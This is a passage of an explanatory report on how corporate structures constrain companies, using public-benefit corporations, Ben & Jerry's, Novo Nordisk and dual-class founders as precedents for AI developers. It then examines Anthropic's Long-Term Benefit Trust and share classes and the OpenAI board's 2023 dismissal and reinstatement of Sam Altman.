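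Under the general rule for charter amendments, which now applies, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power must approve it. Shareholders cannot start the process, which gives a committed board a veto, but a controlling shareholder can usually replace the board and could therefore end the commitment alone. xAI dropped its Nevada benefit status in 2024. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue that this greater freedom to leave casts doubt on what the statute provides to a company and whether its benefits can survive a stock-market listing.

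A company that wants a stronger commitment can write a higher threshold into its charter. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, an empirical study of listed PBCs, similarly concludes that PBCs are bound to their purpose in theory, but that the statute's default rules have limits that undermine their value as a commitment. Knowing that a company is a PBC therefore tells one little about the strength of its commitment without reading its charter.

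### Who invests in PBCs

Companies can adopt the PBC form and still raise money from conventional investors. *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) identifies all 295 Delaware PBCs that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019, including the shoemaker Allbirds and the insurer Lemonade. Together they raised over $2.5 billion, much of it from conventional venture capital firms that expect a profit. PBCs raised money at about the same stages of growth as other start-ups, though in slightly smaller rounds.

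Their data also gave some support to the suspicion that companies use the form for publicity. PBCs that sold to consumers, who might pay extra for a good cause, attracted larger investments on average than other PBCs. Dorff and his co-authors considered other explanations and did not call the form a sham. They concluded that PBC status was probably secondary for investors, who would tolerate a wider purpose as long as the company also pursued profit.

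The study measures funding, so it cannot show whether the 295 companies treated anyone better than they would have as ordinary corporations. That would require comparing similar companies facing similar temptations, and companies that choose the public-benefit form are likely to differ from the rest before they choose it. The funding also doesn't show how much the form constrains companies, because venture capitalists may have accepted a real constraint or seen that the constraint was weak.

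### Ben & Jerry's, whose guardians had a contract but no votes

When Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield sold Ben & Jerry's to the consumer-goods company Unilever in 2000, for a reported $326 million, they tried to protect the ice-cream company's politics by contract. According to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, the merger agreement preserved an independent board to lead the company's social mission and protect the integrity of the brand. Because Unilever owned the shares, the independent directors had only the rights that the agreement gave them.

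The arrangement had lasted about two decades when it was first seriously tested in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever got around the decision by selling the brand's trademark rights in Israel to a local company, and it settled the resulting dispute with Ben & Jerry's in 2022. An owner that cannot overrule its guardians may still be able to transfer the disputed business to someone they don't control. An AI company could do much the same by licensing a model to a partner with looser rules.

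In 2024 Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued Unilever. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report, they accused Unilever of censoring statements about the war in Gaza, trying to suppress planned criticism of Donald Trump at the start of his second term, and forcing out a Ben & Jerry's chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

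Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and the conflict got worse. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the independent board, lost her post that month. By 1 January 2026, according to Magic Baltimore, only the chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever remained. Magnum said that it had not dismissed anyone and that the departed directors had become ineligible, some because they had exceeded a term limit and others because of alleged misconduct.

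The guardians say money was also used against them. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, won permission to join the lawsuit after Magnum stopped funding the foundation. Magnum replied that it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its changes were ordinary governance in line with the merger agreement.

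On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He read the agreement as giving neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over appointing and removing directors. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments they said Unilever had missed. Five days later the company named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen called the appointments improper and said the "heart and soul" of the company was at stake. A spokeswoman said the appointments were about having the right governance under the agreement.

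Neither side has proved its account. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and that Magnum alleges she was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Fried and Reiter, who think the guardians harmed investors and their own mission, would have some sympathy with an owner that wanted to remove them. Even on that view, the protection failed. The founders had bargained for a board with real responsibilities, but when the owner replaced its members, Castel found that they had no right to bring the company's claim. Magnum's promise gives less protection if the people best placed to object cannot get a court to decide whether it was broken.

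### Novo Nordisk, whose foundation has the votes

The closest precedent for the OpenAI Foundation is the industrial foundation, a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business and has no owners itself. Industrial foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. Nobody can buy such a foundation, and it has no heirs who could fight over an inheritance.

The economist Steen Thomsen has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he wrote with Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, uses Danish data to compare them with companies under other kinds of owner. They changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that, among companies listed in Copenhagen, those owned by foundations performed no worse financially than the others.

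These results counter the objection that a company without profit-seeking owners must decay, but they may make foundation ownership look better than it is. Founders tend to give a foundation a business that has already succeeded, and companies that fail young never reach that stage. Survival is also not evidence of good conduct, since a company can last a century and do harm throughout.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 that a foundation owner can act quickly. According to Parameter's *Novo Nordisk Board Resigns in Power Struggle With Top Shareholder*, it holds more than 25% of the shares and over 70% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The company had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. In May 2025 the company ousted its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, over concerns that it was wasting its early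 lead in obesity drugs (Jacobsen, 2025, *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members*).

The Foundation then disagreed with the board over how much else had to change. In a statement reproduced in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Novo Nordisk's Chair, Vice Chair, Stepping Down in Board Shake-Up* (2025), the chair, Helge Lund, said that the directors had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, whereas the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". He gave the Foundation's majority of the votes as a reason for calling a shareholders' meeting to elect a new board. On 21 October he and six colleagues announced that they would leave, and by 14 November only five members of the old board remained. They were four directors elected by employees and Kasim Kutay (Novo Nordisk, 2025), who runs the company that manages the Foundation's investments (Fortune, 2025).

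Shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair at that day's meeting (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen was a former chief executive of the company and already chaired the Foundation. The overhaul took 24 days from announcement to vote, less time than Ben & Jerry's guardians had spent on almost any single stage of their lawsuit.

The Foundation used its power for a commercial purpose. Sørensen complained that the old board had reacted too slowly to problems in the American market, according to Finance News Network's *Novo Nordisk Boosts Board with Industry Veterans*, and his first nominees, in February 2026, had long experience in the pharmaceutical industry. By then the shares had fallen 49% in a year, Insider.gr reported. The fall is weak evidence about whether the Foundation was right, since most of it came before the new board had done anything.

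The episode proves that a foundation with enough votes can remove a board that disagrees with it, but not that it would do so to stop a profitable misuse, when the share price would be rising and investors would not be asking for change. The result also weakened a check on the company's board. Before November, the Foundation's chair could judge that board from some distance, but Sørensen now leads the board he has to judge.

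### Founders' votes as a company ages

Like the Foundation, a founder with extra votes can dismiss the board, but the founder also has a private fortune at stake. Investors in such companies seem to do well early on. According to figures from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites, technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class fell 2.4 points behind. The extra votes may not be the cause, since founders who can obtain such terms may have better companies to begin with.

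The advantage appears to fade. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, matched American companies that had unequal voting rights with similar companies that had one class of share and followed both over time. The companies with unequal voting rights started out with higher valuations, but on average the premium had disappeared six to nine years after listing.

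The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel had given reasons to expect this in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A founder's vision is worth most when the company is young and the founder understands its market. Later the market changes, and the founder ages or loses interest. Founders also tend to sell shares over the years while keeping their votes, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes.

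Founders with extra votes also usually keep control after it has stopped being useful. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and would be worth $110 billion if its founder gave up the extra votes. A founder who owns 5% of the shares would gain $500 million. If control is worth more than that to them, in status or in the freedom to pursue their own projects, they will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on $9.5 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that unequal votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them.

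Their reasoning applies to a founder's conscience as well as to business talent, since both can decline while the founder keeps the votes. The valuation studies are less useful for judging misuse. A founder who refused dangerous but profitable work would lower the share price, just as an incompetent one would, and the two cases look the same in the data. A fixed expiry date also has a drawback for the public that investors may not mind, since a limit that only the founder upholds could lapse with the founder's votes.

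### What carries over to AI companies

The most obvious difference is that AI developers need far more money. The 295 companies in Dorff et al.'s sample together raised about as much in seven years as Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing capacity in two months. Denmark's foundation-owned companies borrow cautiously, and a company like Novo Nordisk could pay for its growth from drug profits. An AI developer that relied on its own profits would probably drop out of the race to build the most capable models, and its refusals would then matter less.

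Companies can raise money without selling votes. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's Class N shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, carry no vote except where the law requires one. But MPower's experience suggests that a shortage of cash can also give lenders control. Its lenders began with a quarter of the stock and obtained control because the company needed money within days. An AI company committed to years of payments for data centres could be in the same position if its revenue fell, and after *Drakes Landing* a well-advised board that gave in to lenders would have little to fear from the courts.

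There is no good precedent for a government that both buys from a company and threatens it. The West Bank dispute comes closest, because Ben & Jerry's directors took a position that mattered to governments. But they were opposing their own parent company, whereas a defence ministry may get its way even when a company's board and owner both oppose it.

Directors or trustees of an AI company would also find it harder to learn whether its products were being misused. Ben & Jerry's directors could see where shops sold the ice cream, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation could read sales figures and a share price. Trustees who wanted to know how an intelligence agency used a model might need security clearances, and the company might not be allowed to tell them. Even if the trustees found out, courts would be slow to help. Castel ruled five years after Ben & Jerry's decision on the West Bank, and he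 still left parts of the case undecided.

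## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic's founders did not think that becoming a public-benefit corporation would be enough, because shareholders, most of whom want a return, would still elect the directors. In September 2023, Anthropic therefore announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a shareholder that can vote but has no financial stake in the company.

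Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, the effects, good or bad, that a transaction has on people who had no part in it. A supplier can raise its price to cover the risks it runs, but someone who falls ill because a stranger used a chatbot to grow a pathogen had no such chance. Anthropic expected AI to create such harms on a scale that ordinary corporate governance handles badly. It hoped the trustees would give its leaders a reason to test models for catastrophic risks, or to guard them against theft by foreign states, even if a rival then reached the market first. It did not want the trustees to intervene in daily business.

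### The design of 2023

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as the children of someone who has died, and those beneficiaries can sue a negligent trustee. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a type allowed under Delaware law that has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its goal is the same as the company's, so the trustees must hold Anthropic to the balance of interests that the law requires of a public-benefit corporation.

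According to Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, the company can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Both would have a motive to sue trustees who cost them money. Trustees who ignored the misuse of Claude would have less to fear, because the people harmed by that misuse could not sue.

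Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Neil Buddy Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, both charities that work in poor countries. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to keep one another accountable. The short terms also mean that a trustee who wants to confront the company can be replaced within a year if the others prefer to avoid conflict.

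The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It increased the Trust's power gradually because it reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow. The delay also gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes in a structure it called an experiment.

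Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, and they can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse if the cost would be clearly unreasonable or if it needs to keep a customer's information confidential. The confidentiality exception matters for misuse because evidence of a dangerous deal would often be in a customer's contract.

### Who has filled the seats

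The Trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data-software company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported that on 13 February 2026 Anthropic named Chris Liddell to its board. Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the first Trump White House.

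On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board, and that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. This was about two years and seven months after the promise. The majority depends on counting Liddell, whose February appointment Anthropic had not credited to the Trust. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital held the other three of the seven seats.

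By the October filing, Hastings was lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. According to reports that month, one of the seven board seats was vacant. A vacancy matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because six directors can split evenly, and the company's charter from before the listing gave the chief executive a second vote in a tie if he was also a director.

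Turnover has been higher among the trustees than among the directors. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 as Bahl and Robinson left. In a parting statement that Anthropic published, Robinson praised its leaders and trustees for their commitment to safety and said that this commitment had endured as the company grew. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Shah, who chairs the Trust, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He and the three newer trustees hold four of the five places.

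### Five classes of share

Anthropic confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026. It published the document on 26 October and filled in most of the missing figures on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Trading began on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 each, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion, and that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to other companies.

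Anthropic kept the listing from giving control to whoever bought the most stock by dividing its shares into five classes. Only two classes entitle holders to any of the company's profits or assets.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
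| F | Founder LLC, a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the board seats that the Trust does not fill | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share's number of votes adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which cites the final prospectus. If holders of Class A shares have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion (10 billion × 50.1 ÷ 49.9). If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the founders' single Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes. The founders could therefore sell almost everything they own and still control the result of a vote. When they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, Founder LLC's percentage did not change.

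The founders' own Class A shares give them more votes. Financial Express lists holdings of about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders, including some options and shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of others. At $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares if everyone with a right to shares has claimed them. Roughly 5.6 billion of those are non-voting, judging by the holdings of Amazon and Alphabet in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). That leaves about 12.5 billion Class A shares. The founders hold nearly 14% of these, which gives them 7% of all votes. Together with Founder LLC's votes, they would have about 57%.

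The true figure is probably higher, because employees have not yet claimed all their shares, and unclaimed shares cannot vote. If each founder's personal holding carried 1.6% of all votes, the seven would together have about 61% (50.1 + 7 × 1.6). This total assumes that all seven agree, since the founders need not vote their own shares the same way as Founder LLC.

The members of Founder LLC have usually agreed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report, describes a group that left OpenAI together in 2020 and has stayed united since. Some of them first met more than a decade ago. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It is harder to gain control of seven votes than one, but seven old colleagues, two of them siblings, are likely to make the same mistakes. Wise points out that Benjamin Mann,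 who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member.

Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than the usual majority of members. If the founders deadlock, the Class F votes generally follow those of Class A holders, but only if enough Class A holders take part. As founders leave, fewer people may control the same 50.1%. Once only three founders remain, two could direct it if the majority rule still applies.

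If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment and the arrangement ends. The founders' extra votes could therefore last about eighteen months after the number falls below three. Class A holders would then elect the minority of directors whom the founders used to choose, while the Trust would keep its majority. The Standard adds that the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

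### Dismissing the chief executive

Suppose the trustees suspect Dario Amodei of letting a large customer use Claude in a way the usage policy forbids, and they want him removed. They cannot dismiss him themselves, so they have to work through the board.

The trustees first need evidence. They can ask the company for the contract, but it can reply that the customer's information is confidential. A director has a stronger claim to see the contract, so the trustees might have to persuade one to look at it for them.

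The board then votes. With all seven seats filled and an ordinary majority rule, dismissing him takes four votes. If both Amodeis and the third shareholder-elected director support him, all four directors chosen by the Trust must vote against him. The trustees cannot order a director who disagrees to change their vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and not to whoever elected them.

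However, the trustees can replace the doubter. This may take three of the five trustees or more, depending on the trust agreement, which Anthropic did not publish when it announced the Trust. They would also need a candidate willing to join the board of a $1.5 trillion company and immediately dismiss its founder. A determined group could probably find one, but the search would give Amodei time to win over the other trustees.

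If one of the shareholders' three seats is empty, the Trust's four directors still outnumber the other two. If one of the Trust's seats is empty, the result could change. The vote could be three against three, and a motion to dismiss him would fail even without his second vote. The second vote would be more useful to him for getting something approved, such as the contract itself. The trustees could prevent both outcomes by filling their seat.

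If the vote succeeds, Amodei loses his job but may keep his influence. His seat on the board depends on the general vote, so the other founders can keep him there. He also keeps the votes from his own shares. He might lose his vote inside Founder LLC, since Financial Express describes that vote as belonging to each "continuing founder". Even then, four of the remaining six founders could still direct the Class F share.

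Neither Founder LLC nor Amodei could reinstate him, because the board appoints the chief executive. The founders' informal power might matter more. They include the heads of Anthropic's science, computing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside its models) work. If they threatened to leave together, the new board would face running the company without them while the company owed $895.4 billion under existing contracts, by National Law Review's count. The trustees have no shares to lose in such a fight, whereas each founder had a stake worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, which reduces their personal interest but still leaves each with about $4 billion.

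### Ending or changing the Trust

After a vote like that, the founders might try to take away the Trust's power. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on one with the directors, but that route should now be closed. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe that protects shareholders, and the required supermajority was to rise as the Trust's power grew.

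In this example the trustees would refuse to agree, so the failsafe would be the only remaining option. How the failsafe works is the most disputed question about the Trust, and the published accounts conflict.

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, objected that shareholders could "apparently overrule, modify, or abrogate the Trust", and that Anthropic had published neither the terms nor the majority required. The size of the majority matters because shareholders are unlikely to overrule the Trust if doing so takes nearly every share, but if a few large investors could do it, the Trust would be independent only as long as they allowed it.

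He later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and quoted from it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. One clause sets two alternative thresholds. The first requires separate approval by the founders, by at least half of the preferred stock from Anthropic's first funding round, and by 75% of the voting power of the other preferred stock. The second requires 85% of all voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting stock, and is the source of the claim that an 85% vote can overrule the Trust.

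Stein-Perlman himself doubted that the clause was the failsafe. He read *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* as letting the Class T stock exist forever unless the Trust chooses to convert it, and as barring Anthropic from taking away the holder's power while the stock exists. He admitted that this "seems crazy", since it contradicts what the company had announced. The failsafe may be in the trust agreement, which would explain the contradiction. Shareholders then could not abolish the Class T stock but might be able to change who controls it or what the trustees may do with it.

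Delaware law gives his reading some support. Only the board can propose a charter amendment, and the Trust elects most of the board. A class of shares also normally gets a separate vote on any amendment that would take away its special rights, so the trustees could vote the proposal down. A failsafe that works without their consent would have to be in the documents beforehand, for example as a condition that cancels the Class T share once enough shareholders ask for it.

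All of this concerns the charter before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees may be able to do this through the new Class E shares, which let them vote only on a few limited matters. Changes to the Trust would be an obvious one to include. Libnanews reports only that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment.

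Mowshowitz's account is the most recent of the detailed ones and probably the best guide to the present rules, but the exact threshold remains uncertain, and it matters a lot. If the old 85% rule survived and the Class F share counts towards it, the founders, with 57% to 61% of the votes, would need between three-fifths and two-thirds of everyone else's. Investors with just over 30% of the Class A shares could block them. Amazon and Alphabet, which together own about a fifth of the company, would normally have no say.

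If the Class F share did not count, the founders would hold only about 14% to 22% of the votes. They would need overwhelming support from investors and staff to remove the Trust, though they might have just enough votes to stop anyone else from removing it. If the rule instead requires the agreement of the founders and a majority of employees, the seven founders could remove the Trust with employees' support and without consulting investors. Employees whose wealth is in Anthropic's stock might well prefer the founders to trustees who had just dismissed the chief executive.

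The trustees could use their remaining time to replace directors or publicise the dispute. Stein-Perlman found that the earlier charter gave them five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the total votes. He would have preferred a threshold of 2%. The trustees could call a meeting within five days, but would hardly have time to recruit four directors.

Changing the company's purpose is another way to weaken the Trust, because the trustees' duty changes with it. Anthropic has already reworded its purpose once. Delaware documents found by Willison (2026) show that in 2021 it promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and it later adopted the present wording about humanity's long-term benefit. The change looks harmless, because both versions leave directors about as much freedom. The Standard describes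 a further safeguard: if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit. The freedom directors have under those rules limits how much this safeguard helps Anthropic.

### What the trustees have done with their power

Most of the Trust's known actions are appointments. It has put four people on the board and replaced most of its own members. It also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to a restricted group of users in the spring of 2026. If so, the trustees had some influence on a decision about misuse and favoured caution. But Anthropic's executives limited the release willingly, so this case does not show what would have happened if they had wanted to sell the model to everyone.

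Anthropic made two harder decisions in February 2026, before directors chosen by the Trust had a majority on the board. It refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on military use, and it removed a pledge to pause development that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that links required safeguards to its models' abilities. The trustees could have expressed their views, but they could not have replaced enough directors to decide either matter.

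Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had already given part of an answer in its 2023 announcement, where it wrote that the structure had to resist attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but that nobody was likely to get the design right the first time. It expected to make most changes by agreement with the trustees, and made the failsafe harder to use over time for the same reason. This is a fair defence of having an override. Without one, five people who choose their own successors could keep control of a very large company however badly they used it, which is close to what Fried and Reiter fear.

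It is a weaker argument for keeping the terms secret. Anthropic can protect its shareholders with either an 85% rule or a 60% rule, but the public needs to know which one applies to judge how much protection is left for everyone else. Publishing the full trust agreement would do the company little harm, unless the terms are less favourable to the trustees than people assume.

Mowshowitz worries instead about who the trustees are. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The appointments support his view. Christiano, the one founding trustee known mainly for technical research on AI safety, left after seven months, and his successors come from foreign policy, law and central banking. The board's safety and risk committee consists of a drug-company executive and a former finance chief.

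Such people may be good at choosing directors, which is the trustees' main task. A pharmaceutical executive has experience of products that can kill if a company releases them too early. They are also used to dealing with governments, and are less likely than a researcher to depend on Anthropic for their standing. But when executives tell them that a model is safe to sell, they will have to rely on somebody else's technical judgement, and most of the people best placed to supply it work for the company.

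## Why did the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 not last?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive by their own vote in November 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. Anthropic's trustees have a less direct way to remove a chief executive, and there is no public sign that they have ever tried. Much of what the public knows about Altman's dismissal and return comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

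### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and the charity's board also governed the for-profit company that OpenAI added in 2019. In its statement on the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the charity's mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The independent directors held no equity in the company.

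A charity has no owners who could vote its directors out. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired as an expert by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that a charity's directors must be faithful to its purpose, in addition to their ordinary fiduciary duties. In his view, a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Investors in OpenAI's for-profit company had no vote on Altman's dismissal, and the board had no duty to protect their returns.

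The board had six members, and four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

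OpenAI relied heavily on investors and employees who had no vote on the dismissal. Its leaders believed they needed massive outside investment, according to depositions by McCauley and the former technology chief Mira Murati that OpenAI's lawyers played at the trial (The American Bazaar, 2026). Most of that investment came from Microsoft, which put in $13 billion and supplied custom-built supercomputers. In return it received a share of the profits and a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, Piedmont Exedra reports. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

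### From the memo to the return

For at least a year, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the published part of his October 2025 testimony, he said he had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several others left the board. When he discussed his concerns with the independent directors, they asked for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions.

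On Friday 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered their work. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

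Over the weekend, Altman's supporters organised while the directors looked for another leader. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees about an "evil coup". The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft needed only 24 hours to complete the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire the two men and many of their colleagues.

The directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had suggested it. He recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. According to Lopatto's (2026) courtroom summary of her testimony, Toner called making Dario Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

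By Sunday evening Murati was negotiating with the board and texting Altman about his return. The Verge Today (2026) counts 78 texts between them in 14 hours. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked how things were going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." The board had decided to replace her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

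On Monday hundreds of employees signed a letter in which they asked the board to resign and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. AIChief puts the eventual number at more than 750, nearly the whole staff of about 770. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

The board agreed to take Altman back on Tuesday 21 November. Neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat at first, though Altman did in March 2024. Altman also accepted an independent investigation. D'Angelo stayed as a director, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. At the trial, jurors saw texts in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed new directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft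 CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

### Legal power and practical power

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, meaning a court would have recognised their decision as valid. Practical power depends on whether the people needed to carry out a decision cooperate. Altman did lose his job, but the directors could not make anyone work for his successor.

An employee who dislikes a new chief executive may still stay, because leaving could mean giving up shares and colleagues, and a new employer may not have the same equipment. Microsoft's offer removed most of these obstacles, because staff could move together to a company that had the computers and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

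The threat then grew stronger with each signature. Someone who wanted to stay at OpenAI had little to gain by staying alone, and their shares would be worth much less if everyone else left. Signing was also easy, since it did not commit anyone to resign that day. Fewer people would probably have gone to Microsoft than signed the letter, but the directors would have had to risk the company to find out.

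Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and was also offering to hire its staff. Nadella told the jury he had feared that employees would leave en masse, which would have hurt Microsoft as well. But Microsoft was better protected against OpenAI's collapse than the board was, because it would still have its rights to the technology.

The directors could still have refused to give in. Sutskever remembered executives telling them at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent with the mission. Legally, she may have been right, because a charity's purpose can matter more than the survival of a business it owns. But much of the research would have continued at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders, while OpenAI's board would have kept full authority over a company with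 hardly any employees.

The directors made it easier for people to turn against them by explaining so little. Their statement gave no example of Altman's lack of candour. A later message to staff ruled out malfeasance and any problem with safety or finances, and blamed a "breakdown in communications", Fortune (2023) reported. Nadella said he questioned board members and never got a clear answer. Employees could not tell from the two statements whether the directors had discovered something serious or had simply fallen out with their chief executive.

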